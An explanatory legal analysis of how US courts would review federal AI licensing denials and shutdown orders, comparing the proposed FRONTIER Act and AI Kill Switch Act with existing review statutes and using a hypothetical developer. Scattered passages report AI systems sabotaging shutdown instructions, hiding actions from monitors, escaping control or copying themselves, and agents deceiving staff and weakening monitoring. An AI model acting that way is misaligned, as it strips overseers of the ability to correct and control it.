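# Judicial review clauses for AI licensing and shutdown decisions in the United States

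## How courts review a federal agency's decision, and what a review clause changes

In judicial review, a court decides whether a government agency acted lawfully. A company that disagrees with a US federal agency's decision can usually ask a federal court to cancel it. Congress can change this process for a particular agency by writing a review clause, the part of a statute that sets where, when and how someone can challenge the agency's decisions in court. These clauses have become important for artificial intelligence because members of Congress have proposed letting a federal agency refuse licenses for AI systems or order developers to shut them down. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, states what courts may not do, while the AI Kill Switch Act, also from 2026, mostly leaves those limits to be inferred. Where Congress doesn't specify a rule, courts apply default rules, most of which come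 from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

### The default route

The APA's rules on judicial review are in sections 701 to 706 of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code. Under section 702, anyone wronged or adversely affected by an agency's action may ask a court to review it. Congress amended that section in 1976 so that the government can no longer defeat such a suit by pleading sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent. The amendment does not extend to money damages, so a court that finds a decision unlawful can cancel it but cannot use the APA to make the agency pay for the losses it caused.

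The APA does not give any court the power to hear the case, so challengers rely on 28 U.S.C. 1331, which lets federal district courts (the federal trial courts) hear civil cases that arise under federal law. According to *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, section 1331 is an adequate basis for jurisdiction in practically any suit against an agency.

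A challenger must normally wait for final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and legal rights, duties or consequences follow from it. A draft finding fails that test, so a court will review it only when it reviews the final decision. Once the decision is final, the challenger need not ask the agency to reconsider or appeal to a higher official there, unless a statute requires such a step or an agency rule requires an internal appeal and suspends the decision in the meantime.

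The judge then works mainly from the record, the material that the agency had before it, and looks for the faults listed in section 706. One such fault is legal error. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what a statute means, where they once accepted any reasonable reading by the agency. They review an agency's judgment calls under the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard, asking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision reasonably. Judges may not substitute their own view of the right answer, but agencies still lose under this test fairly often. The reasons ACUS catalogues include inadequate facts, an unexplained break with past practice, neglect of alternatives and a sanction out of proportion to the offense. Courts also set aside decisions that violate the Constitution or skip a required procedure. If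 a statute required a hearing on the record, they ask whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. Courts do not overturn a decision because of an error that made no difference.

This process takes months or years, and the agency's decision ordinarily remains in force during it. Under section 705 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, however, the agency may postpone the effect of its own decision, and the court may do so "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". Such a court order is called a stay, and judges deciding whether to grant one consider the strength of the challenger's case as well as the injury.

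These review rules do not apply in two cases listed in section 701. One is when another statute bars review of the action. The other is when the action is "committed to agency discretion by law". The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* describes this second exception as depending on whether a court has a meaningful standard for judging the agency's action. Shutting down an AI model might fall under it if the law let an official do so "whenever the official sees fit". It probably would not if the law required a finding of a specific danger, because a judge could ask whether the agency made the finding and had grounds for it.

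### One developer, two decisions

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) outlines what an AI licensing law could cover. Under what the paper calls approval regulation, a developer would need the government's permission to train a model, release its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) or offer access to it over the internet. The paper's templates are the federal regimes for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. In a hypothetical example, such a law has no review clause, and a developer called Tamarack already sells access to one model and wants to train a larger one.

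Tamarack applies for a license to train the larger model. In March a staff reviewer sends a letter saying that the safety plan looks weak. Tamarack cannot sue over the letter because the agency has not yet made a decision. In June the agency's director signs a license denial, which is an agency's refusal to let a developer train, deploy or use an AI system. The denial is final, so Tamarack can sue directly in a federal district court. If the agency had not acted on the application, Tamarack could have sued over the delay, since section 706 also lets courts compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Tamarack argues that the director misread the statute's definition of a dangerous model, a question the judge decides without deferring to the agency. It also argues that the director ignored favorable test results in the file, and on that point the judge defers to the agency.

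If Tamarack wins on the test results, the judge sets the denial aside and sends the application back to the agency for a new decision. Tamarack still has no license, and the agency may well refuse again with better reasons.

Section 705 does little for Tamarack while it waits. If a court suspends the denial, Tamarack is back to a pending application, as it was in March, and still has no permission. The section also lets courts "preserve status or rights", but a first-time applicant has very little to preserve.

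Now suppose the agency gives Tamarack until midnight to switch off the model it already sells. This is a shutdown order, which stops or restricts the training, deployment or use of an AI system already under way. If the agency has labeled it a fourteen-day pause pending tests, the government's lawyers will say that the agency has not finished deciding and that the suit comes too early. Tamarack will reply that the order already binds it and that its customers are leaving. That reply has some support in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, a Supreme Court case about drug labels, in which Justice Harlan (1967) observed that courts had read the finality requirement "in a pragmatic way". But both halves of the *Bennett* test still apply, and a short pause with a real end date is less clearly final than an open-ended ban.

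Tamarack's complaint goes to the same district court and makes the same kinds of claim, but this time its lawyers first ask for a stay, and they want it that night. A stay of a shutdown order lets the model run again, which gives the company everything it wants for as long as the stay lasts. The agency will resist for the same reason. If it believes the model is dangerous, losing the stay may matter more to it than losing the case two years later.

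Tamarack could also keep the model running and wait for an enforcement proceeding, a case the government brings to punish a violation of an order or compel obedience to it. Under section 703, the company may defend itself there by arguing that the order was unlawful, unless the law gave it a "prior, adequate, and exclusive" chance to say so. The Supreme Court majority in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a dispute over junk faxes, treated that section as the default for all enforcement cases. A developer that trained a model without a license could raise the same defense. Waiting is risky, since a company that loses owes whatever penalties built up in the meantime.

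### What Congress can rewrite

A review clause can alter nearly every step that Tamarack took.

| Step | Default rule | What a review clause can put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal district court | One named court, often a court of appeals |
| Claims | Any statutory or constitutional objection | Only certain objections, or all but certain objections |
| Deadline | Six years, under a general statute of limitations | A much shorter period, often 60 days |
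| Standard | Independent judgment on law, deference on the agency's judgment calls | More deference, or less |
| Interim relief | A stay where the court finds it necessary | No stay, or a stay only on a stronger showing |
| Later defenses | The developer may attack the order in an enforcement proceeding | No such attack |

The choice of court affects most of the other choices. In a district court, a single judge hears the case and can take evidence where the agency's record falls short, and the loser can appeal. Congress often requires a petition for review instead, which is filed directly in a court of appeals. A panel of judges decides the case on the agency's record, and the loser can then appeal only to the Supreme Court, which declines most cases. The Hobbs Act of 1950 uses this process for orders of several agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory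 Commission. A party has 60 days to file in either its home circuit or the D.C. Circuit, and if parties file in different circuits, one court of appeals hears all the petitions.

This design suits agencies that hold hearings. Justice Kagan described the usual sequence in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. An administrative law judge inside the agency takes evidence and rules, the agency's commissioners review the ruling, and the company can then petition a court of appeals. By that point the agency has already done the trial court's work of taking evidence. An emergency shutdown order would reach the court of appeals with much less evidence, perhaps a memorandum and some test results, and appellate judges are poorly placed to gather more.

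Congress has not chosen consistently between the two kinds of court. Mead and Fromherz (2019), in *Choosing a Court to Review the Executive*, describe more than a century of experiments and call the result a "jurisdictional maze", in which the reviewing court can vary even within one statute. So a drafter of an AI law has precedents for almost any arrangement, but a court has no general pattern to follow if the drafter is vague.

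Lawyers describe the effect of these clauses with two terms that overlap in practice. Channeling means sending challenges down one prescribed route, such as an agency hearing followed by one named court, and closing the others. Preclusion means barring courts from hearing a claim. A court that enforces a channeling clause will often write that Congress "precluded" suits in district court, even though the challenger can still get a ruling from another court. For a developer, the practical question is whether any court can still hear its claim.

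Congress can do either of these expressly or by implication. The Medicare statute channels review expressly. It bars suits under section 1331 on claims arising under the program, and in *Shalala v. Illinois Council* (2000), the Supreme Court applied that bar to a challenge to the rules for penalizing nursing homes. The challengers had to use Medicare's own review procedure.

Implied channeling is easier to miss. In 2020 New York and several other states and cities sued in district court over changes at the Postal Service that they feared would delay mailed ballots. They won a preliminary injunction that September and, two years later, summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on one of their three claims. In July 2026, after nearly six years of litigation, the federal court of appeals in Washington threw out the judgment because the states had brought the claim to the wrong place. Judge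 Rao (2026), in *State of New York v. Donald J. Trump*, explained that Congress had sent such complaints first to the Postal Regulatory Commission and then to the court of appeals. This procedure displaced the district court even though no provision expressly closed it and the statute says people "may" complain to the commission. The states argued that the commission's 90 days for acting on a complaint would have run too close to the election, but Rao refused to recognize a general exception for irreparable harm. She left open whether the district court could have acted at the emergency stage.

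Some claims can go to district court even when a statute implicitly sends review elsewhere. Axon, a maker of police equipment, could sue there to argue that the agency's judges had unconstitutional protection from removal, under factors the Supreme Court first set out in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994).

### The presumption in favor of review

Courts presume that Congress wants agency action to be reviewable. The leading case is *Abbott Laboratories*, in which drug manufacturers challenged a regulation that made them print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label. The food and drug statute provided a special review procedure for certain regulations but not this one, so the government argued that Congress must have meant to forbid any suit before enforcement. Justice Harlan rejected that inference. He wrote that courts should restrict access to review only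 on "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress intended the restriction, and that making some acts reviewable is weak evidence that Congress meant to shield the rest. The statute also described the special procedure as an addition to other remedies, which weakened the government's argument.

The presumption of review can be overcome, but courts read the exceptions narrowly. In 1982 the Supreme Court found that Congress had implicitly barred courts from reviewing some Medicare disputes. Congress had allowed court review of benefit amounts under one part of the program but only a hearing by an insurer under the other, and the Court concluded that it had deliberately kept small disputes under the second part out of court. In *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986), the government argued that this bar also covered a challenge to a regulation that set how insurers calculated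 the amounts. The Court disagreed because the challenge concerned the method used for all payments rather than the amount of a single payment.

The government can overcome the presumption by pointing to specific statutory language, specific legislative history, longstanding court decisions that Congress has left alone, or an intent that is "fairly discernible" in the detail of the statutory scheme. The justices have never applied the "clear and convincing" standard as a strict rule of evidence. In practice, it means that review goes ahead where substantial doubt remains about what Congress wanted. A statute's silence about review doesn't bar it. The House committee that reported the APA in 1946 wrote that a failure to provide for review "is certainly no evidence of intent to withhold review". If a shutdown law never mentions courts, Tamarack can therefore still use the full default route,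 including district court.

Judges require much stronger evidence to find that a statute implicitly bars review than to find that it implicitly channels review into a special procedure, because a challenger has more to lose from a bar. The drug makers' claim lay outside the special procedure, so if the court had treated that procedure as exclusive, they could not have sued until the government took enforcement action against them. The states' claim in the postal case fell within the commission's procedure, which ended in review by a court of appeals. An AI law that provides an agency hearing and a petition for review for license denials, but omits shutdown orders, would probably leave challenges to shutdown orders in the district courts. If the same procedure covered both, it would probably close the district courts to most challenges, even if the law didn't say so.

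## The review clauses in AI bills and in laws already used against AI companies

On July 23, 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a federal department order an AI developer to stop running a model. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the same power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sponsors are Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran.

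Neither bill requires developers to obtain a license, so both review clauses cover only shutdown orders. The FRONTIER Act requires a license for the outside organizations that would audit the largest developers, but the section creating those licenses has no review clause. If Commerce denied an auditor a license, the auditor would challenge the denial in a district court, which is the default route.

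### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft, dated the day before the bill's introduction, covers any "imminent catastrophic risk" from a frontier model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an imminent risk is one that is present or impending. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

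The Secretary acts in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of risk, takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal.

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, on June 1. Tamarack has until June 11 to request a hearing. If it makes the request that day, the Secretary has until July 11 to hold the hearing and rule. The Secretary may choose an officer to preside, but must show that "adequate evidence supports the order" and give Tamarack all the information behind it. The provisional order expires by July 16. A final order must come before then, and one that began on July 16 would run until October 14.

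Section 8(k)(1) bars almost all court review until Commerce issues a final order. Under it, a provisional order is not final agency action, and no court has jurisdiction to review or pause one. Once Commerce issues a final order, a court can review the lawfulness of both orders. The draft provides no way to challenge in court a provisional order that expires without a final one. If Commerce let Tamarack's provisional order lapse on July 16 and never issued a final order, the company would have lost more than six weeks of business without ever becoming entitled to ordinary review.

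The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same or similar conduct unless the facts are materially different. It is less clear how Tamarack could enforce that rule. Section 8(l)(3) lets a developer sue over restrictions that do not comply with section 8, which seem to include an improper second order. But section 8(k)(1) exempts only certain constitutional claims from its bar, and the government would argue that a suit under section 8(l)(3) is not exempt.

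After a final order, the federal district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction. It is also the exclusive venue for "any civil action" seeking review of the order, so Tamarack's customers would have to sue there too. The court must set a schedule within ten days of filing and move as fast as it can. The draft sets no deadline for filing the first suit, though a developer facing a 90-day order has little reason to wait. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington.

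Filing suit does not pause the order. The court may set aside or stay a final order "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges deciding whether to grant a stay ordinarily only estimate the strength of the challenger's case, but this wording might require a judge to decide that the order is unlawful before pausing it.

A developer that ignores an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison. Section 8(k)(5) bars the defendant in an enforcement proceeding from contesting the validity of a final order. It does not mention provisional orders, but section 8(k)(1) requires any later challenge to a provisional order to be made in the review case in Washington, so a defendant probably could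 not contest one in an enforcement proceeding either.

The exception in section 8(k)(7) preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the bill, is unconstitutional. Tamarack could therefore bring a structural constitutional claim on the first day, and section 8(k) would not require it to sue in Washington.

The exception probably does not help a developer that believes the government is punishing it. Suppose Tamarack's chief executive had criticized the president, and the company thinks the order is retaliation. Tamarack would be challenging one use of the power rather than the section itself, so it seems the claim would have to wait for a final order. Its lawyers could argue that the Secretary has no "authority" to retaliate. But if courts accepted that argument, almost any constitutional objection to an order would fit the exception, and the bar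 on early review would lose much of its effect.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, may order such a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. The Secretary's response must be proportionate but can include ordering a complete shutdown. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

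Its review provisions take up three short paragraphs. If the Secretary issued an order against Tamarack on June 1, the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Tamarack could also file a petition for review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, by July 31. The 60 days run from the order itself, so time spent on reconsideration would leave less time to prepare the petition. Courts often treat a decision as not yet final for a party that is waiting on its own request for reconsideration, so asking for reconsideration might also delay the petition by a few days.

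The bill does not make the D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction exclusive, though a court might still infer exclusivity from the procedure, as the court of appeals did in the postal case. The bill also sets no standard of review, which would probably leave the APA's ordinary grounds in place. It does not address constitutional claims, or whether a company can contest the order when the government seeks penalties. Those penalties can reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

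Under the text, a reconsideration request would not pause a shutdown order. Some press coverage has reported the same of an appeal, but the text applies the rule only to the reconsideration request. The order would remain in force after Tamarack filed its petition, as agency decisions ordinarily do, but the D.C. Circuit would keep its usual power to grant a stay, with no special restriction like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

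Developers would reach a court much sooner under the Kill Switch Act, but the court might have less to examine. The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding and offers a hearing before the first suit. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to report the determination to Congress, but doesn't require a statement of reasons for the developer. If the Secretary also let the five days pass, the case could reach the D.C. Circuit without any response from the department to the company's objections.

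Only the company that received the order can file the petition. A hospital that relied on Tamarack's model would have to argue that it could sue in district court under the APA. Challenges to the department's general rules on shutdown capability would also go to district court under the APA, because the review paragraphs don't cover them.

### Laws the government has already used

Two existing laws show how far Congress has gone with review clauses in other fields. The first, 41 U.S.C. 1327, concerns orders that exclude a supplier or its products from federal purchasing because of a risk to the government's supply chain. It became important for AI companies in 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk and Anthropic went to court.

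Section 1327 is more explicit than either House bill about which court hears a case. It allows one petition to the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction, within 60 days of notice, and bars all other judicial and administrative review of these exclusions. The court may set aside an exclusion on grounds close to the APA's usual list, including violation of a constitutional right and lack of support in the record. The government may show classified evidence to the judges without showing it to the company.

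The other law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the Commerce Department's power over exports of commercial technology. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts the department's work under that law from the APA's review provisions and designates no other court to hear challenges. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted wholly outside their legal powers, but courts accept the second argument only in extreme cases. The company has no evident way to bring an ordinary claim that the department ignored the evidence.

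The Commerce Department used its export-control powers on June 12, 2026, to prohibit Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, one of the company's most advanced models. Officials were worried about what such models could do in cyberattacks. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the order as unprecedented and says that in practice it forced Anthropic to end public access. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models. The department lifted the order after 18 days, and the models returned on July 1.

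Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would make the bill's own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law, Anthropic could have taken the Commerce Department's order straight to the district court in Washington and argued that the department had bypassed that procedure. The department would probably have replied that it acted for a different reason, to control foreign access to sensitive technology. The outcome would have depended on whether imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the department's reasoning.

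If Commerce had used the new procedure instead, Anthropic would have had less access to a court, because an 18-day provisional order would have ended before ordinary judicial review became available.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | 41 U.S.C. 1327 | 50 U.S.C. 4821 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | D.C. district court, then the D.C. Circuit; no ordinary review before a final order | D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit | None named |
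| Exclusivity | Express | Not stated | Express | Not stated |
| Deadline | None for the first suit; 30 days to appeal | 60 days from the order | 60 days from notice | None stated |
| Standard | Arbitrary-and-capricious, or otherwise unlawful | Not stated | Close to the APA's usual grounds | None; the APA's grounds do not apply |
| Interim relief | No automatic stay; a stay only if the order is unlawful | Reconsideration request does not pause the order; court stays not mentioned | Not stated | Not stated; APA stays unavailable |
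| Later defenses | Barred for final orders | Not stated | No review outside the petition | Not stated; the APA's default defense does not apply |
| Constitutional claims | Exception for claims against section 8 or the Secretary's structure or authority | Not stated | Listed as a ground for the petition | Not stated |

### Anthropic's draft and the state of the bills

Congress could also require the government to go to court before blocking a model. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and great enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model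 escaping its developer's control. According to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, the request would go to a judge of the district court in Washington, and no other federal department could halt a frontier model on its own.

Under this draft, the model keeps running until the government persuades a judge to stop it. The developer does not need a stay, and any delay in court works in its favor. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June order supports that view, since Commerce forced two models offline without asking a judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company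 would update the language on overriding state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds. Neither change would give Commerce the power to act without a judge.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for legislation that would include a government power to block risky training. Any bill based on this plan would need to settle whether an agency could use that power by its own order or would first need a judge's approval.

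Neither House bill has become law. In early September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu had called for the Kill Switch Act to pass within the year.

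Both bills will die when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and any new version could contain a different review clause. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear.

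### How much review to allow

The main argument for limiting review is speed. Rep. Ted Lieu pointed to AI models that were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). OpenAI later reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding work. A misbehaving agent can do a lot of damage in the days it takes a court to read the first filings. If developers could choose among the country's 94 federal district courts, they would look for a sympathetic one, and a single judge could let a model run again before the government had assembled its evidence. Sending every case to one court reduces that risk.

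Supporters of limits on judicial review can also point to irreversible harm. The developer loses revenue if a court wrongly leaves a shutdown order in place, but if the court wrongly lifts the order, somebody may obtain a weapon design or a model may copy itself beyond anyone's reach. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to create emergency powers before a crisis forces it to.

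But a mistaken shutdown can also do permanent damage. Tamarack could not recover its losses by winning an APA case, and customers who had moved to a competitor might not return. Some of those customers may run essential services. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this danger by requiring the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules on shutdown capability. The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to keep an order in force during court review, but a much weaker reason to delay the review.

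Secrecy can support either side. The government may rely on intelligence sources, or on test results that explain how to make a weapon, and will not want to reveal them in open court. But a developer cannot easily correct errors in secret evidence. Section 1327 lets judges see classified material in private. The FRONTIER Act's hearing provision goes further for developers by giving them everything the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified information. If Congress worried about leaks, it could adopt section 1327's approach to evidence and still let a judge review the order early.

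The risk of retaliation is one of the strongest reasons for early access to a court. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It was already fighting the Pentagon's designation, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded testimony from its executives. This does not prove that officials were punishing the company. The commission was also investigating OpenAI, and both firms had disclosed serious incidents with their AI agents. Still, a company in Anthropic's position would have reason to distrust a hearing run by an officer the Secretary had chosen.

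The Kill Switch Act also leaves considerable room for officials to make honest mistakes. The incidents it covers include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition requires no minimum level of harm, so a fairly ordinary malfunction might qualify. The duty to act proportionately would limit the response, but only a court could enforce that duty against an unwilling department.

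A single court could hear claims of retaliation or clear factual error within days while the shutdown order stayed in force. The Kill Switch Act comes fairly close to this arrangement, though it sets no timetable for the D.C. Circuit. The FRONTIER Act sets a fast timetable but starts it only after a final order. Allowing these claims during the provisional period would force government lawyers to defend an order during an emergency. It would also let a developer with a strong case avoid waiting up to 45 days for a judge to hear it.

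## Exclusive venue in Washington and the Anthropic supply-chain cases

Both House bills would send the main challenge to a shutdown order to Washington, the FRONTIER Act to the district court and the AI Kill Switch Act to the D.C. Circuit. Congress has already passed laws that send other licensing and national-security disputes to courts in Washington. In March 2026, Anthropic challenged its exclusion from Pentagon contracts there, as one of those laws required. The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, which did not specify a court, so Anthropic filed another suit in San Francisco the same day. The two courts reached opposite results.

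### Why Congress names one court

Without a review clause, a company suing a federal agency may file where the agency's officials work, where the events took place, or where the company has its headquarters. Many of the largest AI developers are based in or near San Francisco, so the district court there and the Ninth Circuit would hear a large share of AI cases. A developer based in Texas could sue there, and its appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit.

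Those two courts of appeals might interpret a phrase in the Kill Switch Act, such as "loss-of-control scenario", differently. The Department of Homeland Security would then have to apply one definition to a company in San Francisco and another to a company in Austin, even though both have customers nationwide. Sending every challenge to one court would give the department a single definition to apply.

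Exclusive venue also prevents forum shopping, which a company can otherwise do by suing alongside a plaintiff based in a more favorable district. It also saves time, because the parties don't have to argue about transferring or combining cases, and the judges already know the statute when the second case arrives.

Another common reason for exclusive venue in Washington is that the courts there hear many cases involving classified evidence and have routines for handling it. This experience matters less in some disputes than the government's lawyers suggest. In Anthropic's California case, those lawyers filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

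The drawback of exclusive venue is that no other court of appeals can interpret the statute. The D.C. Circuit has eleven judgeships but usually sits in panels of three, so two judges can settle what it means. Later panels must follow that reading unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. The Supreme Court takes many of its cases because courts of appeals disagree. Exclusive venue prevents such disagreements, so a mistaken reading could last for years.

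The Hobbs Act offers a compromise by letting a challenger choose between its home circuit and Washington. If challengers choose different circuits within ten days of an order, a lottery picks one court to hear all the challenges. Each order normally gets one ruling, but over time several courts interpret the statute. The drawback for the government is that it can't know in advance which judges will hear a case. Officials might use a shutdown law only a few times a decade, so the benefit of hearing from several courts would come slowly.

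### A petition or a lawsuit

Congress must also choose between a trial court and a court of appeals. Suppose Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, receives a final shutdown order supported by a short memorandum and some test results. Tamarack believes the tests were run on the wrong version of its model.

If Tamarack petitions the D.C. Circuit, no witness will testify about the tests. A district judge could hear an engineer testify, accept sworn statements explaining how the model works, or order the agency to add missing documents to the record. On constitutional claims, the judge can sometimes let the company demand the government's internal emails.

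Starting in district court adds a round of appeals, in which the D.C. Circuit usually examines the agency's decision afresh and gives little weight to the district judge's view of the record. The district court stage therefore adds little when the agency has already held a full hearing.

The Administrative Conference took roughly this view in a 1975 recommendation on choosing a court. It favored sending decisions made on a record straight to the courts of appeals when the loser would usually appeal a district court's ruling anyway, or when the issue was important enough to need an appellate ruling. It considered district courts suited to large numbers of smaller cases in which few people appealed. In 2021 the Conference asked Congress to remove traps from review statutes, such as the risk of losing a case because a lawyer gave the opening document the wrong title.

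Broadcast licensing follows this pattern. Under 47 U.S.C. 402(b), if the Federal Communications Commission denies a company a station license or revokes one it holds, the company must appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days. Most other commission orders fall under the Hobbs Act. The boundary between the two provisions is unclear enough that lawyers sometimes file under both.

An AI license denial that followed a hearing would fit the broadcast model well. The Hobbs Act offers a partial solution for an emergency shutdown order backed by little evidence. The court of appeals can transfer the case to a district court if the agency held no hearing and the parties genuinely dispute an important fact. The Kill Switch Act has no such provision, so the D.C. Circuit would have to decide Tamarack's complaint about the tests from the written record or send the case back to the department.

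### How fast the TikTok case moved

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act shows how quickly exclusive review in Washington can work. The act, which became law on April 24, 2024, gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's US business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. It gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to the act and to decisions made under it. Challengers had 165 days from enactment to contest the act and 90 days to contest a decision.

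TikTok and ByteDance filed their petition on May 7, and both sides asked for a ruling by December 6. The court heard argument in September and upheld the law on December 6, 213 days after the petition. A week later it refused to suspend the law while the companies went to the Supreme Court. The justices heard the case on January 10, 2025, and upheld the law on January 17, two days before the sale deadline.

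No agency had compiled a record, so the parties filed sworn statements directly with the court of appeals. The government also submitted classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court decided the case without relying on that material, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased it had done so.

A shutdown law could copy this clause, but the timing would be much worse for developers. TikTok kept operating during judicial review because Congress had set the deadline nine months ahead. If Tamarack had to take its model offline on the first day, it would probably lose most of its customers over the same 213 days of review.

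### What a filing mistake costs

When a clause gives one court exclusive authority over a type of case, a case filed elsewhere can be dismissed even if the challenger is right about the law. In April 2025 Learning Resources, an Illinois company that makes educational toys, sued in the federal district court in Washington over tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency-powers law. It won a preliminary injunction the next month, though the judge put the order on hold during the appeal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with the company that the law did not authorize tariffs, but it ordered the company's case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade in New York could hear it.

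Learning Resources still benefited from the ruling because a wine importer had brought the same claim in the right court and the justices decided both cases together. Without the importer's case, Learning Resources would have had only a dismissal after ten months of litigation.

The mistake was so serious because the clause limited jurisdiction, meaning a court's power to hear a case. A defendant who doesn't object to an inconvenient venue in time loses the objection, but the other side or the judges themselves can raise a lack of jurisdiction at any stage. Courts can often transfer a case filed in the wrong court, and the law then treats it as filed on the original date. That protects the developer against a missed deadline, but the developer still loses weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order lasts 90 days, so a dispute about jurisdiction could take up much of that time.

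The FRONTIER Act is at least clear. The Kill Switch Act does not say whether review in the D.C. Circuit is exclusive, so a careful lawyer would file there within the 60 days and might also sue in a district court on any claim that the petition may not cover.

### Objecting to somebody else's license

Exclusive review also raises the question of who may seek review in the named court. A developer can challenge the denial of its own license. If the agency grants the license, a neighboring state, a rival company or a safety group may want to challenge it.

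The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in nuclear licensing in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent reactor fuel in west Texas. The state had sent the commission comments opposing the plan. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, had asked to intervene in the licensing proceeding, and the commission had refused. Both challenged the license in the Fifth Circuit, which canceled it.

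The justices reversed by six votes to three. Under the Hobbs Act, only a "party aggrieved" by an order may petition, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that commenting on a proposal does not make somebody a party to a licensing case. The parties are the applicant and anyone the commission allows to intervene. Fasken could ask a court to review its exclusion from the proceeding, but it had already done so in the D.C. Circuit and lost. Kavanaugh also refused to let the challengers avoid the rule by arguing that the commission had acted wholly outside its powers, an argument he compared to a "Hail Mary" pass. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the dissenters, thought that both challengers had participated enough to count as parties and that the license was plainly illegal.

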